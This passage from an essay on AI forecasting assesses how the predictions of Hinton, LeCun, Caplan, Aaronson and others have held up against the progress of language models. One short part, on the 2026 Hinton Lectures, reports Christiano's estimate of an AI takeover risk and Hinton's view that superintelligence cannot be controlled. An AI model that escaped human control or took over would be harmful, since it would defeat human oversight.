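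Hinton had concluded that hospitals would not need radiologists because software would read images better than they did. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time reading images. They also talk to patients and other doctors, choose which scans to do and supervise them. If software halved their reading time, it would save 18% of their hours. If the rest of their work grew with the number of scans, a 22% increase in scans would use up that saving, and hospitals tend to do more scans when scans become faster and cheaper. Many of the cleared products also look for a single condition and do worse in hospitals whose equipment differs from that of the hospital that supplied their training data.

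Hinton told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Being wrong only about timing is one of the excuses on Tetlock's list, though Hinton's claim may yet prove true. His claim that he meant only the reading of images is hard to accept. Nobody would stop training radiologists merely because software was going to help them. Their training takes years after medical school, so a country that had taken his advice in 2016 would have run short of radiologists in the 2020s.

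Most of the failed predictions about language models underestimated what machines would do. Hinton's failed prediction, which was about a job, overestimated it. This is a good reason to discount his forecasts about employment, but a weaker reason to discount his 2023 estimate, which was about capability and which he hedged.

### An object on a table

LeCun's best-known prediction is from a podcast interview in January 2022. He did not think anyone could make a machine intelligent by training it on text alone, because text contains only a tiny part of what we know about the world. He said it is obvious that an object on a table will move with the table when he pushes it, but he believed no text in the world explained this. He concluded that a model trained on text, however powerful ("your GPT 5000 or whatever it is"), would never learn it.

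GPT-5000 stands for any amount of scaling, so LeCun is claiming that scaling could never produce a model that answers the question, and one success is enough to refute him. ChatGPT, released ten months later, could answer it, and GPT-4 easily answered it and many variations. The models had not simply learned the answer from LeCun's interview, because OpenAI had gathered nearly all of ChatGPT's training text before he gave it.

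In March 2023 LeCun posed a harder puzzle. Seven gears stand in a ring, each meshing with its two neighbours. If gear 3 turns clockwise, which way does gear 7 turn? None of the gears can move, because neighbouring gears have to turn in opposite directions, which is impossible around a ring of seven. In a widely shared exchange, GPT-4 gave this answer only after a user added that the question came from LeCun, who doubted the powers of AI.

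LeCun may have been right that no text stated the fact about the table, but he was wrong to think that a model could learn only what text states. People write about coffee spilling when somebody bumps the table, luggage on carts, and passengers on trains. A network trained to predict the next word in millions of such passages will predict better if it learns a rule that covers all of them.

The example does not refute LeCun's wider claim that most human knowledge does not come from language. At Harvard he supported that claim with an estimate. A language model trained on 10¹³ tokens, at two bytes each, has received 2 × 10¹³ bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two million fibres of the optic nerves carry about ten bytes a second each. The total is 1.1 × 10¹⁵ bytes, or 50 times as much. He made the same comparison that month on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript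 for Yann Lecun*). But bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn, since a child staring at a wall receives as many as a child watching a football match. Children who are blind from birth miss nearly all of this visual data and still know what happens to a cup when someone pushes the table.

Some experiments favour LeCun more. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025), his group at Meta trained a network to predict an abstract summary of the hidden parts of videos rather than every pixel. They then tested it with a method that psychologists use with babies, which The Decoder describes. They showed the network pairs of clips, one possible and one impossible, such as a ball rolling through a wall, and measured how far each clip departed from its predictions. The impossible clips departed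 further. Networks that predicted pixels, and chatbots that could process video, did little better than chance. This is good evidence that LeCun's method learns some physics from video, but weaker evidence against language models, because a chatbot may correctly state that balls do not pass through walls and still fail to detect when one does in a clip.

MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes research on whether a model that predicts well has learned what lies behind its data. Models had done so in very simple artificial worlds with two or three possible states, but their picture became less accurate as the number of states grew. With the board game Othello, models could predict which moves were legal but did badly at inferring the arrangement of the pieces. The Othello result is in dispute because other researchers had earlier read the board from the activity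 inside such a network. At a minimum, correct answers do not guarantee a correct picture of the world, which is a much weaker claim than the one LeCun made in 2022.

### Errors that multiply

LeCun's other argument concerns the way language models write, one token at a time, with each choice final. Engineers call such models autoregressive. Let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer off the track of correct answers. Then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

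$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

which shrinks exponentially as answers get longer. "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed," he wrote on a slide at Harvard, and added that nobody could fix this without a major redesign. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, works out how fast the decay would be. If e is 1%, the chance of a correct answer halves about every 70 tokens, and if e is 0.1%, about every 700. At the lower rate a model would get an answer of 10,000 tokens right about once in 22,000 attempts.

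The algebra is correct, but as Miranda points out, it assumes that the error rate is the same at every token, that errors are independent of one another, and that the model can never recover from one. The last assumption matters most. Suppose that a model which has gone wrong has a probability r, at each token, of noticing and getting back on track. Over a long answer, the departures from the track and the returns to it balance, so the share of the time p that the model spends on track satisfies

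$$p\,e = (1-p)\,r, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{r}{r+e}$$

With e at 0.1% and r at 1%, p is about 91% at any length. One commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* also argued, without algebra, that a model that reasons in writing can correct a wrong answer before it finishes, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

When LeCun posted the argument online, he pointed to a possible remedy. He compared the problem to a known one with machines that learn by copying good behaviour, which never see how to get out of trouble and so need examples of mistakes being corrected. The training behind reasoning models such as o1 provided something close to this, because it rewards attempts that end correctly, including those that began badly. These models still write one token at a time. LeCun's formula, with a fixed e, predicts that o1 should have done worse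 than GPT-4o on the AIME exam because it wrote far more tokens, but it did much better.

On 10 September 2025, a year after o1, LeCun repeated at a New York University seminar that auto-regressive LLMs were doomed, as PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports. His argument still applies where r is close to zero. For example, if a model has never learned an obscure date, rereading its answer will not help. But in mathematics and programming, a proof checker or a test can expose the mistake.

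### What LeCun changed and what he kept

In his Harvard slides from March 2024, LeCun listed "Reasoning, planning, math" and the use of tools such as calculators and search engines among the things language models were not good for. In Seoul on 12 October 2026, he said that language models perform very well at programming and mathematics, according to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Korea Herald report. He explained that these tasks involve predictable sequences, whereas most events in the physical world are much harder to predict.

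He has reversed his position on mathematics. His explanation fits his theory, but he offered it after the fact, and "predictable" is a strange word for the steps of a new proof. I think a better explanation is that answers in mathematics can be checked. If so, models should also improve at physical tasks wherever a simulator can check their attempts.

LeCun's evidence about the physical world has hardly changed, and it is the part of his case that has held up best. In 2024 he pointed out that a seventeen-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, while no car could drive itself everywhere. In Seoul he repeated the comparison and added that nobody has a robot that can do a new task without training.

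LeCun has also acted on this view. He left Meta and founded AMI Labs to build world models, which predict how a situation will change if somebody takes a certain action, so that a machine can plan by trying out actions in its predictions. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reported that he was calling language models a dead end in July 2026. A few weeks earlier, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he was raising $1 billion for his own company while warning that other AI laboratories faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they charged more. He now has a large financial interest in language models falling short. He held the view years before he had that interest, but changing his mind will now cost him more.

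LeCun said at Harvard that machines would eventually surpass people in every domain and that we should welcome it. In the autumn of 2026, he said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*), and he called Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, deluded.

LeCun and Hinton both think that adjusting a language model after training, by rewarding the answers people like, does not make it reliably controllable. LeCun infers that engineers will have to replace language models with machines that have fixed safety objectives built in. Hinton sees companies making the uncontrollable models more powerful every year. LeCun's calm about today's systems therefore depends a good deal on their staying weak, and he has already had to partly revise his position on that question.

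### Hinton in 2025 and 2026

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in physics in 2024, has kept his estimate of when general-purpose AI will arrive and become more definite in his other views. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he called five to twenty years a reasonable bet. He had given the same range in 2023, so the latest date moved from 2043 to 2045. He also proposed giving AI systems something like maternal instincts, because a baby and its mother were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent party controls a more intelligent one.

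In a lecture at Queen's University in Ontario in January 2026, Hinton argued that digital computation is inherently superior to biological computation and that this makes superintelligence inevitable. He also argued that chatbots that can see already have subjective experience, according to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026). Three years earlier, he had thought he might be totally wrong about machines overtaking people. Lichtenberg's *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (2026) reported that by June he was saying that we are creating beings much smarter than ourselves, and soon.

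From 9 to 11 November 2026, Hinton hosted the Hinton Lectures, a public series on AI safety in Toronto. *The Hinton Lectures 2026* (AI Safety Foundation, 2026) announced Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on human ratings, as the speaker. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Hinton gave no date in the remarks quoted in *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026). He said that superintelligence was closer than he had ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. He compared the problem to asking a five-year-old to supervise "an extremely tough adult", and said that nature offers few examples of a less intelligent system controlling a more intelligent one.

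He also told the audience that throughout his career he and his colleagues had assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. His 2015 conversation with Bostrom does not support this. He said he was "in the camp that is hopeless" and expected political systems to use AI to terrorise people. When someone else asked whether people could control such a machine, he answered that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones, except perhaps a baby with its mother. He said he continued the research because the prospect of discovery was too sweet. He already feared such machines in 2015, but expected them in 2070 or later.

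## Bryan Caplan's base rates and his bet on exam grades

Hinton and LeCun can argue about how badly their old predictions failed because neither set a rule in advance for judging them. Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, thinks forecasters should set such a rule and bet money on the outcome. In his "Bettor's Oath", he promises to bet on his words, refine them or take them back whenever somebody challenges him. Metaculus, a forecasting site that has turned some of his wagers into questions for its users, described a winning streak of nearly two decades. So when Caplan came to doubt language models, he left a dated record of what he believed, why, and what would prove him wrong.

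### A D in labour economics

In late 2022 Caplan's friends were excited about ChatGPT, and his fellow economist Alex Tabarrok assured him that existing AI could beat most of their students at economics. In December Caplan predicted that ChatGPT would earn a C-, the grade he gives students who repeat slogans without much comprehension. In January 2023 he tested it on his autumn 2022 labour economics midterm and marked its answers with the key and curve he had used for the class. It scored 31 out of 100, and he published the results in *ChatGPT Takes My Midterm and Gets a D*.

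The exam asked students to judge and explain six statements, worth 10 points each, and to answer two longer questions, worth 20 each. One statement was that if a government starts licensing car mechanics and their work gets no better, their wages will definitely rise. Caplan's answer was "true", because licensing reduces the number of mechanics while demand for repairs stays the same. ChatGPT answered "false", suggested that licensing might increase the supply of mechanics, and got no points. In a question on trade, it confused comparative advantage, which depends on what a worker gives up to make something, with making more of it per hour.

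Caplan took the D as a sign that AI enthusiasts show off only the best output. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson compared this to calling a chess-playing horse unimpressive because it wins only three games in ten. Matthew Barnett, who studies trends in AI at the research group Epoch AI, made a similar objection in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Ten years earlier, he wrote, an AI usually could not produce even a coherent answer to an economics exam question. Barnett, who was looking at how quickly the grade had improved rather than at the grade itself, offered Caplan a bet.

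### The terms

Caplan published the agreement in *AI Bet!*. By 30 January 2029 he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI system of Barnett's choosing, which may take each exam only once. Caplan will mark the answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins if the system gets an A or A- on at least five of the six. Each man staked $500, and Barnett paid in advance. If Barnett thinks an exam or its marking is unfair, he can appeal to Tabarrok, who may replace the exam with an older one.

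Caplan put the base rate for new technologies "grossly overpromising and underdelivering" at 95% or more, and cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's remark that nothing is as important as it seems while you are thinking about it. The enthusiasm for AI looked to him like mass hysteria. He allowed that AI might be an exception, but doubted it.

### An A within three months

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and one of Caplan's readers, Collin Gray, gave it the same exam. Caplan scored its answers 73 out of 100, an A, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, he wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C that year, a B in three years, and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. He added: "An A already? Base rates have clearly failed me."

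GPT-4 got full marks on two questions about what a named economist had argued in print. It did worst on the mechanics, again answering "false", and got 3 points out of 10. Barnett had run and marked the exam himself, trying to be as strict as Caplan, and gave it 66. The two men's results differed more on individual questions than in total. On a question about student loans, GPT-4 gave the wrong verdict in Caplan's run and the right one in Barnett's. On the minimum wage, Caplan gave 17 points out of 20 to an answer much like one that Barnett gave 8. The exact score therefore depended a good deal on the run and the marker, though both men gave GPT-4 an A.

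Caplan first suspected that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on his January post, which contained the questions and his suggested answers. This matched the first excuse on Tetlock's list, "The test was flawed." Friends told him that the training data was older than the post, and he then checked for himself using the first midterm for his new public policy course, for which he had set no earlier exams. He reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023), published on 3 April, that GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest in the class.

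One question on this exam asked how large a population must be before strict pandemic measures do more harm than good, if the measures save 800,000 years of life but lower everyone's quality of life by 1% for a year. GPT-4 correctly answered 80 million, because the harm equals the benefit when 1% of the population is 800,000. Some readers thought Caplan was grading for agreement with his politics. For instance, he took points off because GPT-4 did not say that the real use of a universal basic income experiment is to show supporters of the policy that they are mistaken. But such strictness makes an A harder to get, so it is no reason to doubt the result.

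### Has he conceded?

In the post about the 73, Caplan refused to concede because he thought he still had a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. He does not seem to have conceded formally since, and the bet has more than two years left.

His figure makes sense. If a system has a probability p of getting an A on each exam, and the exams are independent, the chance that it gets at least five A's out of six is

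$$p^6 + 6p^5(1-p)$$

With p at 90% this comes to 89%, which leaves Caplan 11%. The same formula shows what he had believed in January. An even mix of A's and B's by 2029 means a p of about 50%, which gives Barnett an 11% chance. GPT-4 therefore turned the bet round almost exactly, in Caplan's own estimation. (Grades from one system tend to rise and fall together, so the true chances were probably less extreme in both cases.)

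Strong models still get uneven grades. Andrew Blair-Stanek and Donald Tobin, law professors at the University of Maryland, graded OpenAI's o3 on the same curve as their students, and its grades ranged from A+ to B (*Is AI's Law School Exam Performance Plateauing?*, 2026). They repeated the experiment a year later with GPT-5.5, which did not do noticeably better, according to ABA Journal's *Is AI getting better at law school exams?*. Two B's in six exams would win Caplan the bet. In early 2025, traders on the prediction market Manifold gave him a 7% chance of winning, a figure listed beside *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a question about an earlier bet of Barnett's.

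### From 5% to 61%

Caplan's base rate makes it possible to work out how far the first A should have moved him. If 95% of much-praised new technologies disappoint, the prior odds that AI is an exception are 1 to 19. Bayes' rule then needs two more numbers, which Caplan did not supply, so these are only illustrations. Suppose that an exceptional technology had a 30% chance of getting an A within three months of the D, since even a great invention might need longer to master one professor's exam. Suppose that an overrated technology had a 1% chance. The likelihood ratio is 30, and

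$$\frac{1}{19} \times \frac{0.30}{0.01} = \frac{30}{19}$$

which is a probability of about 61%. One exam could therefore take a careful believer in base rates from 5% to better than even, without any need to give up base rates.

The 1% may be too low, because an overrated program could also get an A if the answers had leaked into its training data. If that possibility raises the 1% to 5%, the ratio falls to 6 and the probability to 24%. The unpublished exam mattered because nobody could have leaked it, so an overrated program would probably have failed. If an overrated program had an 18% chance of a second A and an exceptional one had a 90% chance, a second A would multiply the odds by 5, bringing them back to 30 to 19.

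The starting probability matters just as much. With the original ratio of 30, a person who began at 1% would end at 23%, and one who began at 20% at 88%.

### Which past cases count

Caplan's 95% was a personal estimate, not based on a list of technologies. Even an accurate count would have depended on which technologies it included. This is the reference-class problem. Every event belongs to many classes of similar events, each with its own base rate, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which one to use.

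ChatGPT belonged to the class of "new technologies that people make a fuss about". It was also the latest in a series of OpenAI language models, each of which had done better on most tests than the one before, which suggested that the next model would get a better grade fairly soon. Another base rate ignores AI and uses Caplan's betting record, which was 24 wins out of 24. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating a probability from a run of successes, adds one to the wins and two to the total, giving a probability of 25/26, or 96%, that he would win the next bet. This estimate is about as confident as his claim about technology, and it is based on a proper count, but it uses no information about language models.

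Caplan's base rate also doesn't match his bet, because the base rate is about whether technologies live up to their promise and the bet is about exam grades. A program could get straight A's and still disappoint everybody who paid for it. A reader made this point under the announcement in January, adding that passing exams has no economic use except to students who want to cheat.

Another comment there contains the best-known objection to reasoning like Caplan's. Someone who applies a 95% base rate of failure to every new technology will always predict failure. They will be right at least 95% of the time, but they will miss every technology that changes the world until it has already done so. The objection is sound against anyone who stops at the base rate, but a base rate is only a prior. Evidence that is 20 times as likely from a real breakthrough as from a fad is enough to overcome odds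 of 19 to 1. Caplan's mistake in January was to count the D as evidence for his side. The grade showed that ChatGPT was worse than Tabarrok had claimed, but it also showed that a program could now write a weak student's exam, which few people had expected so soon.

Barnett had made this mistake himself, as a sceptic, in April 2022. Someone on the forum LessWrong had argued that there was a better than 30% chance of dangerously powerful AI within three to seven years. Barnett and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu replied with *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of what people can.) They bet at even odds that AI would reach no more than one of seven milestones by the start of 2026. Four were scores on tests of general knowledge, programming and mathematics, including a gold medal at the International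 Mathematical Olympiad. The others were a training run of enormous size or cost, a robot that could reliably wash dishes and put them away, and a Tesla that made fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

Two people took the bet. On 4 November 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Barnett announced that he would probably lose. He explained in a comment on Manifold that his forecasts of AI progress had been too slow, and that he had not noticed that the milestones lay on existing trends, so he would expect to win only if progress slowed a lot. The general-knowledge test offers four choices per question, so random guessing scores 25%. At the rate scores were rising, the required 80% was only a few years away. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been doubling every six months, and three and a half more years of that would easily have met the milestone on training. Most of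 the mathematics problems turned out to be routine once he looked at them.

Barnett conceded on 16 March 2023, just after the release of GPT-4, and Besiroglu conceded that December. AI systems met the test and mathematics milestones, but three years after the offer they had not met the Tesla milestone or the dishwashing robot milestone, the only one on which Barnett still thought he had been right.

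When Barnett bet against Caplan in January 2023, he had recently reviewed his own forecast and found that he had never compared it with the trend. Extending the trend was the better method in both bets. This method sometimes fails, because trends end, but anyone betting against a trend needs a reason to think it will end soon. "Most new technologies disappoint" is a weak reason because it doesn't help predict when a trend will end.

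### Apples, pears and free coffee

Two days after Caplan published his second A, the economist Steven Landsburg of the University of Rochester reported that he had given GPT-4 4 points out of 90 on nine 10-point questions from the final exams of his second-year course. He published the result in *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023), a post on his blog, The Big Questions. The older ChatGPT had scored zero.

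One question is about which fruit to buy, if you care about society's gain, when a monopolist sells apples and a competitive industry sells pears at the same price, and you would enjoy either equally. The correct answer is the apple, because a monopolist charges more than the cost of producing one more unit, while a competitive price equals that cost. If both fruits sell for a dollar, producing the pear uses a dollar's worth of resources and producing the apple perhaps 60 cents' worth. GPT-4 recommended the pear on the grounds that monopolies are inefficient.

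In another question, 100 identical people queue every day for raspberries at a controlled price, and the government starts giving them free coffee. Each cup costs a dollar, and the people in the queue value it at 75 cents. GPT-4 subtracted the coffee's value from its cost and found a social cost of $25. Landsburg's answer is $100. The coffee makes queuing more attractive, so people will join a longer queue or get up earlier until queuing is no better than staying at home. The extra trouble uses up everything they gain from the coffee.

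Tabarrok explained in *Claude 3 Opus Also Fails Steve Landsburg's Economics Exam* (Marginal Revolution, 2024) why these questions are so hard for a language model. They need little technique, but the answer the textbook seems to suggest is nearly always wrong. Knowing the textbook and the assigned reading helps a student do well on Caplan's exam but isn't enough for Landsburg's, so GPT-4's two marks are compatible. Together they are better evidence of what it could do in 2023 than either one alone.

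Landsburg's exam is hard for people too. In an article defending the teaching of price theory, Landsburg (2024) described posing one of his questions to top economics students at a prestigious college that no longer taught the subject. They could all explain the theory, but they all got the question wrong. GPT-4's score of 4 out of 90 does not distinguish it from students like these.

Some readers of Landsburg's blog thought he had asked badly, and one got a correct answer by telling GPT-4 to reply as Landsburg would. Landsburg found this mildly impressive. But he argued that a government deciding whether to hand out coffee needs to know what will happen, and a program that can imitate Landsburg or Donald Trump on request doesn't help it choose between them. This is a fair complaint about the GPT-4 of that spring. The dispute resembles the one over Hofstadter's nonsense questions, where a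 hint in the prompt also brought out an ability that GPT-3 did not use by default.

Later models did better on such questions when somebody helped them. In March 2024 Tabarrok found that Claude 3 Opus, then perhaps the best model available, failed some of the same questions but reached the right answers after several rounds of leading questions. He noted that this is little help to someone who doesn't already know the answer. In *Deepseek gets F+ in Econ* (2025), the economist Casey Mulligan reports asking models in January 2025 whether the demand curve must have moved if prices and quantities rise and fall together. It must, because a change in supply alone moves them in opposite directions. Most models answered that it need not have, but gave no counterexample. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 sometimes moved haltingly towards the right answer, and all of OpenAI's models answered very well after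 a small hint to use logic.

The broadest evidence comes from *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026), which tested 38 models on 60 graduate microeconomics problems that had never been public. The best model answered 83% correctly, the median model 58% and the weakest 27%. Akimitsu then added a short, irrelevant passage to each problem, typically 37 words long. Accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points, as much for reasoning models as for the others, yet the models rated the altered problems as easier. Akimitsu ran every model on its default settings and left out two because of their cost, so the strongest systems at full effort may well do better. Landsburg's questions test something close to this, whether a plausible but irrelevant idea leads the test-taker astray, and models still commonly failed in this way in 2026. It is less clear whether the current leading models would pass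 his exam. The thread ends with a reader asking him to try it on o1 or the Chinese model DeepSeek R1.

Landsburg, unlike Caplan, predicted little that later results could test. In the post he wrote that his students could stop worrying about AI outstripping their skills "anytime soon". When Barnett pressed him in the comments, he called himself close to agnostic about what AI could do in 2028 and claimed only to have learned what it could not do in 2023. That narrower claim was right about his own exam, but it does not justify his reassurance to his students.

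### Feast or famine

GPT-4's grades changed Caplan's opinion of what AI could do, but he remained unpersuaded that it would soon transform the world. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, he describes a wager with Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky suspects that AI will change the world economy dramatically, but he isn't sure whether for better or worse. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, the world's real output is at least four times or at most half its 2024 level. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000.

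Output has to grow by about 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. At 3%, roughly its recent pace, it would grow by about 80%. Karnofsky believes that his side would have lost in every earlier 20-year period in history. That is a much firmer base rate than Caplan's 95%, because the reference class is clear and countable. The odds account for this, so Karnofsky needs only a better than one-in-six chance of winning for the bet to be worth taking, while Caplan needs to be more than 83% sure.

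Caplan can consistently hold this view, since a program can get an A in economics long before firms reorganise around it. Barnett also separates the two questions. Because of GPT-4 and its predecessors, he moved his median date for AI that scores very highly on college exams from about 2030 to 2025. He moved his date for AI that radically transforms human life from about 2070 to 2047, and still listed many things that might delay it, such as regulation and war. He has since moved further. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he later argued for the faster side in a debate with a colleague and expected American growth to pass 5% a year in 10 to 15 years.

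Caplan's reason did change, though. In January 2023 he placed AI among the 95% of technologies that disappoint. He now compares it to electricity and the internet, which belong to the other 5% but took decades to have their full effect. He has granted that AI is an exception and is now betting that its effects will come slowly.

The Karnofsky bet is harder to settle than the bet on exam grades. Official statistics may miss some production, such as things that AI systems build in outer space for their own purposes, and Caplan has promised to count that too. Caplan himself will decide whether output has quadrupled or halved, and he wrote that he was humbled by Karnofsky's trust.

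## Scott Aaronson and Dylan Matthews explain why they were wrong

Caplan explained his mistaken forecast in little more than a line, saying that base rates had failed him. Scott Aaronson and Dylan Matthews, who had also doubted AI, published longer explanations. Aaronson, the computer scientist who disputed Hofstadter's theory of loops, teaches at the University of Texas at Austin and is best known for his work on quantum computing. Matthews was a journalist at the news site Vox. Neither had called thinking machines impossible, but Aaronson had said they might be thousands of years away, and Matthews had thought that worrying about them distracted good people from helping the poor.

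### Uncertainty in the exponent

In 2009 Aaronson recorded a video conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had long argued that machines would overtake people and might destroy them. They spent much of it discussing the Singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence improves so fast that nobody can foresee what follows. In his December 2023 blog post *On being wrong about AI*, Aaronson recalled saying that he knew of no principle that ruled out superhuman AI. But his uncertainty about the date was "in the exponent", and for all he knew it would take thousands of years. Aaronson repeated this when Yudkowsky reacted with disbelief.

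That wording comes from memory, but comments on Aaronson's 2009 post about the conversation, *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, support it. One reader objected to the figure of more than 1,000 years. Another thought even thousands of years was too low, because a machine would have to learn about the world through slow experiments.

Aaronson treated Yudkowsky more fairly than many of his own readers did. When one of them complained of Yudkowsky's pushy manner, Aaronson replied that something deep in him rebelled against ignoring an argument because its author seemed like a know-it-all child. He also wrote that it would make sense to be obsessed with the Singularity if you believed it was near and that people could still influence how it went. So he and Yudkowsky disagreed largely about whether it was near.

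A person who is uncertain in the exponent isn't hesitating between 40 years and 50, but between 10, 100 and 1,000. Suppose such a person thought in 2009 that the wait for human-level AI would be between 1 and 10,000 years, with each factor of ten equally likely. The probability that the wait ends within t years is then

$$P(T \le t) = \frac{\log_{10} t}{4}$$

which is 50% for a century and 31% for the 17 years to 2026. Waits of more than 1,000 years get only 25%. If the same person ruled out the first ten years, the figures would be 33% for a century and 8% for 2026. These numbers depend on the limits, which are only illustrations. But any version of this uncertainty gives a substantial chance of human-level AI within the lifetime of somebody born in 2009, and by Aaronson's own reasoning that was a good reason to take Yudkowsky's subject seriously. The figure he repeated in the conversation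 came from the far end of the range.

### The defence and the admission

Aaronson wrote the 2023 essay because people who feared AI were ridiculing him on Twitter over the old recording. He began by defending his past self.

Yudkowsky had not foreseen how it would happen either. He seemed to expect somebody to discover a revolutionary "key" to intelligence, and Aaronson thought his own doubts about that had been right. Engineers instead scaled up neural networks, which gained abilities that neither man expected. Hardly any AI experts had predicted this, and Aaronson knew their views from taking several AI courses between 1998 and 2003. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had come close, but his dates were so precise that Aaronson could not believe they came from a sound method.

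Aaronson also argued that even with hindsight, he knew of no principle from which he should have predicted the result, because nobody understands deep learning well enough to work out which abilities will appear at which scale. Finally, he said he had changed his mind sharply when the evidence arrived, sometime during the pandemic, rather than inventing reasons why his earlier doubts had been correct. He took a two-year position at OpenAI to work on safety, while readers mocked him for not seeing that GPT-3 was a "stochastic parrot", a program that merely recombines text.

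He later added a point to this defence that weakens it. In 2014 it occurred to him that someone could build a vastly better chatbot than those of the day by training it on all the text on the internet. He wondered why the experts weren't trying, and assumed they had a good reason that he didn't know. OpenAI did roughly this a few years later. He had no evidence in 2014 that it would work, but he dropped the idea out of deference to experts who turned out to have no decisive objection.

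Aaronson had thought that "thousands of years, for all I know" expressed radical uncertainty, but he admitted that in practice he had demanded evidence only from people who predicted dramatic change, and not from those who predicted that things would stay the same. He thought most of the world had made the same mistake about COVID in early 2020. His lesson was never to use "radical ignorance as an excuse to default" to the guess that nothing much will change, because that guess is also a forecast and needs reasons.

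He found the lesson hard to apply, because people ridicule anyone who predicts a particular upheaval, and they can point to the whole existing world as evidence against it. He wondered whether he should stop making predictions altogether.

His examples make the lesson look stronger than it is, because he chose them all after the fact. Besides chatbots and the pandemic, he mentioned the Hamas attack of October 2023 and Donald Trump's threat to American democracy. Such lists leave out the predicted upheavals that never came. Ignorance is a good reason to spread one's probability widely, as in the calculation above, but it doesn't support any particular dramatic story.

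### Belkin, Davis and Norvig

Aaronson asked his readers whether in 2010 they had foreseen the AI boom. Mikhail Belkin, a machine learning theorist, answered "Of course not." Researchers in his field thought they understood learning reasonably well, and their theory suggested that such progress should have been impossible with any method in the foreseeable future.

A typical guarantee in that theory has the form

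$$\text{error on new data} \;\le\; \text{error on training data} + C\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where n is the number of training examples, C is a constant, and d measures how flexible the model is. For simple models d is about the number of parameters. If a model has many more parameters than examples, the last term can exceed 100% and the guarantee is worthless. Theorists therefore expected such a model to memorise its examples and do badly on anything new. In practice very large networks often do well on new data, as Belkin's own research helped to show.

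The guarantee has to hold even for the worst possible data, and human language is far more regular. The mathematics was correct, but it did not imply that large networks would fail on language. Theorists who thought it did had treated the lack of a proof of success as a prediction of failure, which is close to the mistake Aaronson found in himself. Belkin concluded that his field had overestimated both its understanding of learning and the complexity of human intelligence. He doubted the lesson would be much use in future except to teach humility.

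In 2010, 2016 and 2019, Ernest Davis, who had tested GPT-3 on nonsense questions, did not foresee the boom. He said his record on all kinds of predictions was dismal. Around 1988 he had been certain that nothing like YouTube would ever exist. He may have judged the networks of the time quite accurately, but he didn't realise how much bandwidth could grow.

Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, said he had never resolved his conflicting views of Kurzweil. Some of Kurzweil's predictions seemed to him wildly optimistic and based on little more than the observation that some things grow exponentially. But Kurzweil's past predictions had been better than Norvig's own, and over the years Norvig had leaned towards trusting that record despite his doubts about the method.

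In 2023, Aaronson did not know whether language models would soon stop improving, as many of his colleagues expected. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), he wrote that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes and that he himself had been wrong. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, which Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a claim about which problems are hard to solve even approximately. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked on the conjecture since about 2009, and she called part of the proof "some alien craziness".

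Bill Gasarch, another complexity theorist, recalled in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that in January he had expected a proof of the conjecture in 10 to 20 years. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Aaronson wrote that the evening before he learned that AI had proved the hypothesis, somebody at dinner asked him whether this was still several years off, and he answered that nobody should be sure of such things any more. On 25 November, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP, the most famous open conjecture in his field, "is not far".

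### A weekend at Google

Matthews had admired effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to do as much good as possible, for its donations to health charities in poor countries. In the summer of 2015 he attended its conference on a Google campus in Mountain View, California, and found that most of the people he met wanted to talk about the dangers of AI. Vox published his article that August, and NextBillion, a trade site, ran its opening as *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015). He feared that the movement was abandoning the poor for a technology that did not exist. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Has Effective Altruism Lost Its Focus on Real Problems?* (2015) quotes his view that the movement's ideas reflected its members' class interests and that computer science majors had convinced each other that their own field mattered most.

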